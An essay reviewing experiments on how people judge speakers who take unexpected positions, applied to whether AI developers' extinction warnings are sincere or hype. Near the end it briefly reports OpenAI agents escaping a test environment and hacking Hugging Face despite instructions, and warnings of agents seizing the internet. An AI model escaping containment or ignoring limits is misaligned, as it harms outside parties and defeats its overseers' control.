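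Participants may have liked his generosity without thinking any better of the opponent. And if praising an opponent wins votes, the praise may be a tactic, like the company spokesman's admission of last spring's spill.

Politicians who break with their party on a major issue can lose much more. Joseph Lieberman, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate in 2000, lost his Senate primary in 2006 largely because he supported President George W. Bush on Iraq (Baum and Groeling, 2008, *Shot by the Messenger*). The Republican congressman Bob Inglis lost a primary in 2010 after advocating action on climate change (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*). Primary voters who wanted someone to fight for their side had reason to reject both men, even if they thought them honest.

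Baum and Groeling tested whether statements that hurt the speaker's own party change opinions of a president. Between spring 2006 and winter 2007, 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, watched a report about a domestic spying scandal and read a story about the war in Iraq. In each version, either Republican or Democratic members of Congress praised or criticized President Bush. The students then said whether they approved of his handling of national security. Praise from Democrats and criticism from Republicans hurt the speaker's own party, while the other two combinations did not.

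Independents provide the clearest test because they identified with neither party. Their probability of disapproving of Bush was about 14 percentage points lower after Democratic praise than after Republican criticism. The difference in disapproval between the two expected messages, Republican praise and Democratic criticism, was small and not statistically significant.

Students who supported a party responded mainly to speakers from their own party. Among Democratic students, disapproval of Bush was 16 points lower when Democratic speakers praised him than when they criticized him, but only 6 points lower when Republican speakers did the same, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Republican students, the gap was nearly 22 points for Republican speakers and very small for Democratic ones. Praise from a Democrat had no more effect on Republican students than praise from a Republican,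 even though the Democrat was speaking against his party's interest. Any extra credit they gave him for that was no greater than the credit they gave a Republican for belonging to their own party.

Every group in the experiment saw either praise or criticism of Bush, so the 14-point gap among independents may have arisen because the Democrats' praise helped him, the Republicans' criticism hurt him, or both. Baum and Groeling edited real news footage, so the speakers also used different words, which may have contributed to the gap. Democratic praise of Bush was so scarce that they attributed remarks by a Republican senator, Charles Grassley, to a Democratic one, Herb Kohl.

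### When the outlet is the surprise

Each story also carried a CNN or Fox News label, so Baum and Groeling could test whether a network gains credibility by going against its reputation. They estimated that 47% of students would disapprove of Bush after hearing praise on a network they considered liberal, and 77% after hearing criticism on one they considered conservative.

A thirty-point effect would be enormous, but the estimates for predictable messages give reason to doubt it. Disapproval was 71% after praise on a conservative network and 64% after criticism on a liberal one. That difference was not significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the messages had persuaded students. Students seem to have disapproved of Bush more when they considered the network conservative, whatever it broadcast.

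This may be because the students who thought Fox extremely conservative already disliked Bush. Baum and Groeling randomly assigned which network's name the students saw, but the students judged for themselves how conservative that network was. Baum and Groeling adjusted for the students' ideology and party, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Jackson and Hoewe's experiments on partisan news outlets produced results in the opposite direction.

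Outside the laboratory, journalists also choose which surprising speakers the public hears. *Journalists' Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations* (Groeling and Baum, 2009) found that American evening news heavily over-represented criticism of a president by his own party. This should make such criticism less informative. Suppose a president has 50 senators in his party, and each would independently criticize a policy with probability 0.05 if it is sound and 0.20 if it is not. Criticism from a randomly chosen senator has a likelihood ratio of 4. But the probability that at least one of the 50 will criticize the policy is 92% if it is sound and nearly 100% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. If producers always look for a dissenter, a viewer who learns only that they found one should therefore hardly change their mind.

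### Hawks and newspapers

Formal models predict that a hawk can win support for peace more easily than a dove. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, describe the earlier evidence for this as mixed. In survey experiments, they found that hawkish leaders were in a better political position at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy.

Surprise is only one possible explanation for this result, which concerns political support. Voters may infer from a hawk's proposal that peace is worth having. They may also expect a hawk to bargain harder, or to be more ready for war if the talks fail. Either belief would increase support for the hawk even if voters learned nothing new about the enemy from the proposal.

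The success of a conciliatory gesture also depends on how the adversary responds. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a hawk who makes such a gesture may face liabilities abroad that could offset the advantage at home. A hawk's record reassures voters at home who worry that a leader will give too much away, but it makes people in the other country more worried that the offer is a trick.

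Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns that had asked people which newspaper they read and whom they planned to vote for. Readers were more likely to support a candidate after their paper endorsed him. The effect was larger when the endorsement was more credible, as when a left-leaning paper endorsed a Republican. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements changed voters' preferences by less than 1% and surprising ones by up to 3%.

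People on the left tend to read left-leaning papers, so comparing the readers of different papers would be misleading. Chiang and Knight largely avoided this problem by comparing readers' opinions before and after a paper's endorsement, as Nieman Lab's *Newspaper endorsements need to surprise to influence* (2008) explains. But something else could have changed at the same time. A paper about to endorse an unexpected candidate may also start to cover him more favorably, or its editors may be reacting to events their readers have noticed too.

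An effect of 3% could decide a close election, but a newspaper can't produce it often, because readers would stop being surprised if a left-leaning paper regularly endorsed Republicans.

### Republicans who correct a rumour

In 2009, opponents of President Barack Obama's health care reform spread a rumour that "death panels" of officials would decide whether elderly and disabled people deserved treatment. The provision behind the rumour merely allowed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay for voluntary counselling about end-of-life care. A Pew poll that August found that 30% of the public believed the rumour. Obama contradicted it at public meetings, with little success.

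In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) proposed that a politician who speaks against his own interest might succeed in correcting a rumour where neutral authorities fail. In May 2010, he surveyed 1,701 American adults online. A control group read no story. The others read a news story containing the rumour that the health care reform required elderly patients to discuss options such as euthanasia with officials. The story appeared either alone or with a correction that cited medical organizations and AARP, which lobbies for older people. Two versions added a politician to this correction. In one, the Republican senator John Isakson called the rumour "nuts". In the other, the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer called it "a blatant lie". All participants then said whether they thought the reform required these discussions.

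| What participants read | Rejected the rumour (everyone) | Rejected the rumour (attentive participants) | Supported the reform (attentive participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 46% |
| The same, plus a Republican | 58% | 69% | 48% |
| The same, plus a Democrat | 54% | 60% | 37% |

All three corrections worked better than the rumour alone, but who gave them made no significant difference in the full sample. Berinsky therefore concentrated on the 55% of participants who had passed two attention checks. This is reasonable, since careless readers could easily have missed a quotation at the end of the story. Among attentive participants, the Republican did nine points better than the Democrat, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.147). If the groups were about equal in size,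 the 95% confidence interval runs from a one-point advantage for the Democrat to a 19-point advantage for the Republican.

Berinsky emphasizes that the Republican correction was the most powerful for supporters of both parties. The detailed results in *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform* are more mixed. Among attentive Republicans, 61% rejected the euthanasia rumour after reading Isakson, compared with 49% after reading Blumenauer. But more also accepted it after reading Isakson (27%, compared with 19%), because far fewer said they were unsure. Isakson seems to have helped Republicans make up their minds, but some of them decided that the rumour was true.

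A second question asked about death panels by name. Among attentive Republicans, 44% rejected the rumour whichever politician corrected it, while 86% of Democrats rejected it after Isakson's correction and 67% after Blumenauer's. Isakson's advantage therefore appeared mainly among Democrats on this question, after appearing mainly among Republicans on the first. Each of these groups had only about 70 people, so chance could easily produce such a pattern.

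Isakson's statement may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seems. The story mentioned that he had co-sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress, so he had a reason to defend it. It added that two other Republicans had done the same, which is separate evidence that the idea was harmless. The Democratic version did not include this information.

The effect had also faded when Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive participants again about a week later. Among those who had read the Republican correction, rejection of the euthanasia rumour had fallen from 68% to 58%, almost the same as in the group that had read no story. Rejection was still higher than the 43% among people who had read only the rumour, but the overall differences between the five groups were no longer significant. A second experiment, with 1,000 people, used only the Republican correction, so it can't show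 whether a surprising speaker works better than a predictable one.

Belief and policy support did not change together. Attentive participants supported the reform significantly more after reading Isakson than after reading Blumenauer, but neither group supported it as much as people who had read nothing. Isakson's advantage came largely from Blumenauer's poor result. Support was lower after Blumenauer's correction than after the rumour alone, though not significantly. In the full sample, 46% supported the reform after the Republican correction and 43% after the Democratic one, a difference well within the range of chance.

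### Republicans on climate change

The evidence from climate change is more favourable. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) reports a survey experiment comparing corrections of misperceptions about the scientific consensus from different partisan sources. People were more likely to believe the facts when a Republican stated them, whatever their own party. Republicans were also more persuasive than scientists, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

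This advantage is larger than Young and de‐Wit's model allows. In that model, a speaker who goes against their own side is only as convincing as an impartial speaker with the same expertise, and most politicians know less about the climate than scientists do. Scruggs says that partisanship increasingly influences how credible people find science, which may explain the difference. If listeners think that scientists have a side too, they will expect a scientist to affirm climate change but not expect a Republican to do so.

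An unexpected position may attract attention as well as trust. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who speak out may be persuasive partly because their statements are rare and risky, and partly because people notice a politician who rejects the party line.

*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) is less encouraging, as its title indicates. It criticizes earlier research on climate change for often failing to isolate the effect of the consensus. The same problem makes partisan corrections hard to interpret. When a Republican reports that scientists agree about the climate, listeners could be persuaded by the scientists' agreement or by the fact that a Republican is reporting it. To separate these effects, a study has to have every speaker present the same facts.

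### Companies that give an unexpected reason

Research on companies has found cases where an unexpected statement reduced trust. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009), in *Just say what they expect you to say*, studied arguments for carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide from power plants and other industrial sites and stores it underground. They told 78 students at Leiden University that a group of either environmental or industrial organizations had written a report on the technology. The group then gave either an environmental or an economic argument for using the technology.

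Students expected the environmental groups to be influenced mainly by environmental concerns and industry mainly by economic ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the influence of environmental concerns at 5.78 for the environmental groups and 2.95 for industry, and the influence of economic concerns at 2.90 for the environmental groups and 6.13 for industry. They also gave higher honesty ratings, again on a seven-point scale, when the argument fitted these expectations.

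| Source | Honesty after an environmental argument | Honesty after an economic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 4.64 | 3.75 |
| Industry | 3.03 | 3.58 |

The difference was significant for the environmental groups but not for industry (p = 0.20). That p-value may slightly understate the evidence about industry, because the industry ratings varied much less than the others. A test on the two industry groups alone would give a p-value of about 0.03 if each group had 19 or 20 students.

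Trust followed the same pattern, but less clearly. The combined effect of the source and the argument narrowly missed significance, and so did the difference for the environmental groups. When Terwel and colleagues controlled for honesty ratings, the effect on trust almost disappeared, as expected if the mismatched argument lowered trust by seeming dishonest. However, honesty and trust were closely correlated (0.76), and the trust measure included a rating of the argument's trustworthiness, so students may have given much the same judgment on both measures.

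*Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) summarizes a further experiment, which looked only at industry and did find the loss of trust. People trusted industrial organizations less when the organizations gave two environmental arguments than when they gave two economic ones. Giving one of each avoided the loss, apparently because the organization no longer seemed to be hiding its interest.

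In these results, an industrial firm seemed less honest when it unexpectedly talked about the environment. At first sight, this contradicts Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, whose theory implies that the firm should have seemed less biased.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the theory concerns unexpected positions, while Terwel and colleagues tested unexpected reasons for a position that the firm's interests could explain. Every organization supported the technology, and only their reasons differed. Listeners who think a firm supports carbon capture for the money can still think so after it talks about the environment, and now they may also think it is concealing its motive. Had the firm opposed a technology that would make it money, financial interest could not have explained its position.

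Reporting bias could also explain the industry result. Terwel notes that people value environmental arguments for the technology more than economic ones, so a firm that uses environmental arguments is telling the public what it wants to hear, much as the former industry man does when he calls for strict controls in front of environmentalists.

The environmental groups are harder for the theory to explain. An economic argument did not fit their background and was not the kind that people prefer, yet students rated the groups nearly a point less honest when they made one. Students may have suspected that industry had influenced the groups. Or they may have judged honesty by whether an organization stays true to its declared purpose, in which case any departure from that purpose would make it seem less honest.

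The style of a message can create a similar mismatch. In *Communicating climate science*, people responded better to a persuasive message if they expected scientists to persuade them, and to an informative one if they expected scientists only to inform them. Trust in scientists explained how these perceived motives affected people's willingness to act.

But companies don't always lose trust when they claim a public-spirited motive. *Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power* (2019) reports three experiments in which suppliers seemed more sincere and won more trust when they said they were investing out of concern for the environment. People may find that motive more believable for wind power than for carbon capture. They may also have come to expect energy companies to claim environmental motives in the decade after the Leiden experiments, in which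 case the statement would no longer have surprised them.

Loss of trust can carry over into opinions about the policy. In another experiment in Terwel's thesis, people who had reason to doubt an organization's integrity were more negative about carbon capture when the organization supported it than when it opposed it. When the organization seemed to have integrity, its position made no reliable difference. The pattern was reversed for competence, with an organization's position affecting acceptance only if people considered the organization competent. A company that damages its reputation for honesty may therefore make people more negative about the technology by supporting it.

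### Where the effect appeared and where it failed

| Case | What researchers measured | Where the effect appeared | Where it failed or was weak | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician praises an opponent (Combs and Keller) | Trust in the speaker; willingness to vote for him | Both rose, regardless of party | Politicians who broke with their party on Iraq or climate change lost primaries | Praise costs little; breaking with the party deprives primary voters of an ally |
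| Praise and criticism of Bush (Baum and Groeling) | Approval of his handling of national security | Independents | Republicans who heard Democratic praise; Democrats who heard Republican criticism | Whether the speaker belonged to the listener's party |
| Hawks who propose peace (Mattes and Weeks) | Support at home | Hawks did better than doves | Possible disadvantage abroad | Voters fear weakness; an adversary may fear a trick |
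| Newspaper endorsements (Chiang and Knight) | Voting intentions | Change of up to 3% after surprising endorsements | Change of less than 1% after predictable ones | Whether the endorsement fitted the paper's leaning |
| Republican corrects the death panel rumour (Berinsky) | Belief in the rumour; support for the reform | Attentive readers, immediately afterwards, though the lead over the Democrat was not significant for belief | Full sample; a week later; no gain in support over reading nothing | Attention, time and the outcome measured |
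| Republican corrects climate claims (Benegal and Scruggs) | Belief about the scientific consensus | Supporters of both parties | Limited effects in the 2021 research on science corrections | Whether the design separates the speaker from the consensus |
| Arguments for carbon capture (Terwel and colleagues) | Perceived honesty and trust | Nowhere | Honesty fell for environmental groups; trust in industry fell in a later experiment | The reason was unexpected, but the position was the same |
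| Motives for investing in wind power (*Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power*) | Perceived sincerity and trust | Both rose when suppliers gave an environmental motive | Not clearly a test of surprise | The motive may have fitted the investment, or people may have expected it |

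## Why can an AI developer's warning be read as honesty or as hype?

In the carbon capture experiments, participants could easily guess what an industrial firm stood to gain. What an AI developer gains or loses by warning that AI could kill everyone is much harder to judge. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. If such a warning drives customers away, the developer is arguing against its own interest, and Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory predicts that listeners will attribute the warning to the facts. If it attracts investors, listeners have an obvious alternative explanation and should discount it. The prediction depends on where the listener thinks the developer's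 interest lies, so two people can hear the same warning, reason correctly, and reach opposite conclusions about the speaker.

### What a warning may cost and what it may bring

The same public warning can hurt a company with one audience and help it with another.

| Audience | What a warning may cost | What it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Fear of the product; delayed purchases | Belief that the product is powerful, or that this seller is the careful one |
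| Investors | Worry about liability and future rules | Belief that the technology is powerful enough to justify its price |
| Governments | Stricter regulation; political hostility | Rules that a large company can afford and smaller rivals can't |
| Courts and insurers | Proof in a lawsuit that the company knew of the danger | A defence against the charge that it hid the danger |
| Recruits | Loss of people who don't want to build something dangerous | Applicants who want to make it safe |

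In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described how talk of AI's immense and dangerous power helps a company raise money, by suggesting that only a few companies can build AI safely, but also frightens potential customers. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a backlash strong enough to drive a movement to ban AI. They had little reason to invent this fear, since readers would not know who had expressed it.

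Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought as early as 2014 that warnings about AI could hurt companies like his. According to a book by Cade Metz that Obsolete cites, he met Elon Musk that year hoping to persuade him to tone down his talk of AI danger, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long list of risks in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's views on AI safety might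 lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas.

This list is weaker evidence than it looks. American companies must disclose risks before they sell shares, and they may face lawsuits if they leave out a serious one, so the law explains much of what Anthropic wrote. It explains the length less well. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. But Anthropic may have had more disputes to describe. Some of the political damage also comes from Anthropic's stance on regulation, which a company could take without mentioning extinction.

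The prospectus also shows how a warning can help the company. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. Investors can read the founders' sentence as a warning, or as a description of a very powerful product and a responsible seller.

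Anthropic's warnings seem to have done little to deter investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. In September, amid new public alarm about safety, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the company was still likely to go public that year. These facts don't show that the warnings attracted the money, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without them.

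### The case for hype

Critics who believe that developers profit from their warnings often call the warnings "criti-hype". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term in 2021, according to Leigh Phillips in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). An outside critic can produce criti-hype by accident, by attacking a technology for powers it doesn't have. A developer that warns of such powers also profits from the exaggeration.

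Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of human extinction help sell AI. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so companies need to justify their high valuations by selling it as the most powerful technology in history. In Serazio's view, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race, and one that dangerous would also seem able to handle work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks that stories of rogue AI agents generate press coverage and impress potential investors. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, connects apocalyptic predictions to the industry's need for capital.

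Seymour adds that the danger can justify the company's existence, on the argument that if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do. By this reasoning, the greater the danger, the more important it is that this particular company has the money to win.

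Research on unexpected positions strengthens the case for hype. People discount a company's boasts about its product. If the company instead confesses that its product may be deadly, they may believe it because the confession seems to go against the company's interest. The confession also contains a claim about how good the product is, and listeners may not notice that they have accepted it. An AI company could therefore gain more from its confession than the river town's spokesman did from admitting to last spring's spill.

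A warning can work as hype without anyone lying. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, publicly backed him up. Seymour does not doubt the good faith of either man. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising.

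He is right, but a sincere warning can help sales without being given for that purpose. Only a warning given to help sales would continue if the speaker stopped believing in the danger. The critics give good reasons to think that warnings can help a company, but much less evidence about why people make them, and the same chief executive could be both self-interested and sincere. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who said on a conference call that the motives were part fundraising and part self-justification, along with a wish for attention and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy, told Axios that some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern.

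Anthropic has paid to broadcast talk of danger, which is the best evidence that a company expects to benefit from it. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI. But the commercial may have been promoting Anthropic's sense of responsibility more than the power of its models. It also seems unusual. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes that included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear helps sell AI, it probably persuades investors rather than television viewers.

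Even among investors, a warning works as hype only on some. An investor who believed that AI would soon kill everyone would have no reason to buy shares, because no one would survive to profit from them. The hype works on investors who accept that AI is powerful but doubt that it will end in disaster, or who think the gamble is worth it. Investors who respond to a warning by buying shares therefore believe the speaker's claim about AI's power, but may not believe the claim about its danger.

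Critics who call a warning "criti-hype" can also leave a gap in their argument. The label applies only if the warning inflates the technology's power, so they have to show that it does. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna try to do this in their book *The AI Con*, which according to Phillips describes AI as elaborate autocomplete. That description looked more plausible before 2026. By September, as SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) mentions, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, though mathematicians had accused it of plagiarism. Such a result doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, but it would make claims about AI's power harder to dismiss as mere salesmanship.

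Some opponents of the AI industry have become impatient with the charge of hype. Blix and Glimmer, who associate AI with job losses and the far right, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling it all hype or advertising is dangerously inadequate for understanding what is happening. By the logic of unexpected positions, they should be somewhat more believable because they have no wish to defend AI companies.

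### Did the industry invent the danger?

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed. The history of the idea counts against this version of the argument. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that viewing the idea as a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades (openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

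Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were among those who warned before the companies existed. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall telling Elon Musk and Sam Altman, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI formally existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

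So the industry did not invent the idea that AI is dangerous, but it may still have found the idea useful. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI. In June 2015, while he was helping to set the company up, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. The early warnings show that people can believe in the danger without being paid to, but they don't explain why a chief executive with shares to sell repeats the warning years later.

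Lovely's second argument is that if fear of extinction served the interests of big technology companies, their leaders should have been eager to spread it, but at the end of 2024 most were doing the opposite. Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought they were overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a big technology company to say outright that AI might threaten human existence.

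This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about any one developer. Nvidia sells chips to every AI company and gains nothing if the public believes that only one of them is responsible. Amazon was already very profitable and didn't need to persuade anyone to fund a risky venture. Both companies could lose money from a warning that is still profitable for a young company that needs to raise billions. Listeners therefore have to work out what the particular speaker stands to gain or lose.

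Comparing what the same speaker said at different times avoids this problem. In 2015, Altman predicted the end of the world. Shortly before his brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, he said he did not think we would all go extinct, and he did not mention extinction in an essay in September 2024. Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on the benefits of AI in October 2024, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks the founders came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew. If warnings had been good for business, these pressures should have made them warn more.

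This is the best of the historical arguments, though Lovely acknowledges that the founders may have changed their minds as they watched the technology develop. A supporter of the hype reading could add that they had less need to stir up fear once money was coming in. Their later behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Ortutay reports that in September 2026, the month before Anthropic published its prospectus, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents directed by an AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year. People who think warnings sell shares can point to the timing, while others can reply that sellers usually try not to frighten buyers just before a sale.

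Altman's audience also seems to have affected what he said. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when he spoke to Congress in 2023, he listed dangers such as disinformation and cyberattacks but not the threat to humanity he had described in 2015. If he had wanted to use fear of extinction to get rules that would burden his rivals, Congress would have been the right place to do it. He may have thought the lesser dangers were enough to justify such rules, or that talk of extinction would sound absurd.

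Lovely's third argument is that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. He describes the bill, which the state's governor vetoed, as the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the United States. The companies' opposition counts against the idea that they were asking for regulation to hold back smaller competitors, though a company can want rules for its rivals and still oppose a bill that would bind itself. The opposition has no bearing on the claim that danger impresses investors. It also makes OpenAI's warnings harder to read as sincere, because a company that feared extinction might have been expected to welcome binding rules.

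Executives' private conversations are more useful for judging their sincerity, because no investor is listening. An employee of one developer told Lovely that he or she had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that their concern was usually genuine. This is not much evidence, since it comes from one anonymous colleague who may have liked the people involved.

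### What a little suspicion does to a warning

A listener who is unsure whether warnings cost developers money or make them money can take both possibilities into account. Suppose the listener starts with a 0.30 probability that advanced AI is a catastrophic danger. If warnings cost developers money, a developer gives one with probability 0.40 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it isn't, like the industry advocate in the river town. If warnings make developers money, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85.

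| Listener's suspicion that warnings pay | Probability of a warning if the danger is real | Probability of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Certain | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.32 |

With a 20% suspicion, the probability of a warning is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51 when the danger is real and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21 when it isn't. The ratio of the two is 2.4, so by Bayes' rule the warning raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 0.30 to 0.51.

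A warning loses more than half its force even when the listener is 80% sure that giving it hurts the developer. Before anyone speaks, the listener expects a developer who profits from warnings to give one 88% of the time, and a developer who suffers for them to do so only 15.5% of the time. Hearing a warning should therefore raise the listener's suspicion that the developer is the kind who profits, from 20% to 59%. For the same reason, developers have a lot to gain by removing small doubts. If something reduced the listener's initial suspicion from 20% to 5%, the same warning would raise the probability of danger to 0.67.

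If warnings make money, a developer that stays silent gives up money, so the listener doesn't expect silence. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.15, or one third, and should lower the listener's probability from 0.30 to about 0.13. If warnings lose money, the listener expects silence, and it should lower the probability only to 0.21. Anyone who thinks that all AI companies profit from fear should therefore find Huang's remark about microwave ovens unusually convincing. A critic can avoid this conclusion by accepting that Nvidia's interests differ from Anthropic's, but then has to defend the charge of hype separately for each company.

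In the last row of the table, someone who is certain that warnings benefit the developer raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.30 to 0.32, because the developer would probably have given the warning whatever the facts. The warning is almost no evidence about the danger, so they should still be very worried, as they should have been before it. Phillips makes a similar point in Jacobin with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which there is a real wolf. The boy's false alarms gave the villagers a reason to ignore his cries, but no reason to think that the sheep were safe.

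A warning would be evidence of safety only if developers warned more often when AI was harmless than when it was dangerous. If they warned with probability 0.95 when it was harmless and 0.70 when it was dangerous, a warning should lower a listener's probability of danger from 0.30 to 0.24. Developers might behave this way, since a company with a disappointing product may need hype more than one with a frightening product. Serazio thinks the sales pitch has become more frenzied as AI's finances have become more precarious. But the record gives this idea little support. Altman and Amodei did soften their tone in 2023 and 2024 while their models were improving, but Amodei was warning again in 2026, when the models were much stronger.

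People who think the danger is imaginary therefore need arguments about AI, and Seymour offers one. He argues in Jacobin that a language model is a fixed function with no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who speak of its goals are describing regularities in what it does, and it is a mistake to treat these as real causes that could generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, danger is less likely, no matter who gives the warning. But a system can do harm by behaving as if it had a goal, even if it has none in Seymour's sense. Phillips gives the example of OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, despite instructions to stay off the web.

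Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their opponents that whether discussing the danger is profitable doesn't affect whether it is real. They ask readers to look at the arguments about AI instead of the schemes of executives. This is good advice for anyone with the time and knowledge to follow it, but most people have to rely partly on what experts tell them, so they still need some way to judge the speakers.

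### Sincere and biased, or sincere and better informed?

If a listener were certain that developers meant every word, the warnings would be in the same position as the honest aid worker's recommendation. Seymour's essay relies on this point more than its title suggests. Because he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, he can't accuse them of reporting bias. He has to argue that they have a knowledge bias, meaning that they would believe in the danger whatever the facts were.

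He has some grounds for it. Many of the people who warn about AI share a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in online forums that have discussed "p(doom)", the probability of disaster, for years. People who expect AI to transform the world or end it have an unusually strong reason to work at an AI company, while those who expect ordinary software have less reason to apply. A sceptic who does join will work every day with colleagues who take the danger for granted.

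Money can strengthen this selection without making anyone insincere. Investors looking for enormous returns will tend to back founders who expect AI to be enormously powerful over those who expect modest improvements. An industry could fill up with honest believers because their beliefs help them raise money. The hype reading and the sincere reading would then both be partly true.

If developers share a background, a listener should be careful about treating each one's warning as separate evidence. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If one such warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, three warnings from people who reached their views independently would have a combined ratio of 8, enough to raise a probability from 0.30 to 0.77. If all three people had absorbed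 their opinion from the same forum, the combined ratio would still be 2, and the probability should rise only to 0.46.

The reply that the concern is older than the companies helps less here than it did against the charge of hype. The first people to warn had no shares to sell, but they were also convinced before any powerful models existed, so what the models later did can't have been what convinced them. Good arguments may have persuaded them, in which case their background is partly a result of the evidence. A listener can't tell whether that happened just from knowing that they made up their minds early.

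Developers may also know more than everyone else. They see models months before the public does, and they see failures that never appear in a product. At a briefing reported by SMC Spain, Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said that a lack of money has left academic research behind the leading companies, and that the companies' lack of transparency makes it hard for outsiders to know what is happening. He also said that there is currently no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk. The lack of transparency he describes weakens that second claim, because outsiders who can't see the newest models are poorly placed to rule out what insiders say about them.

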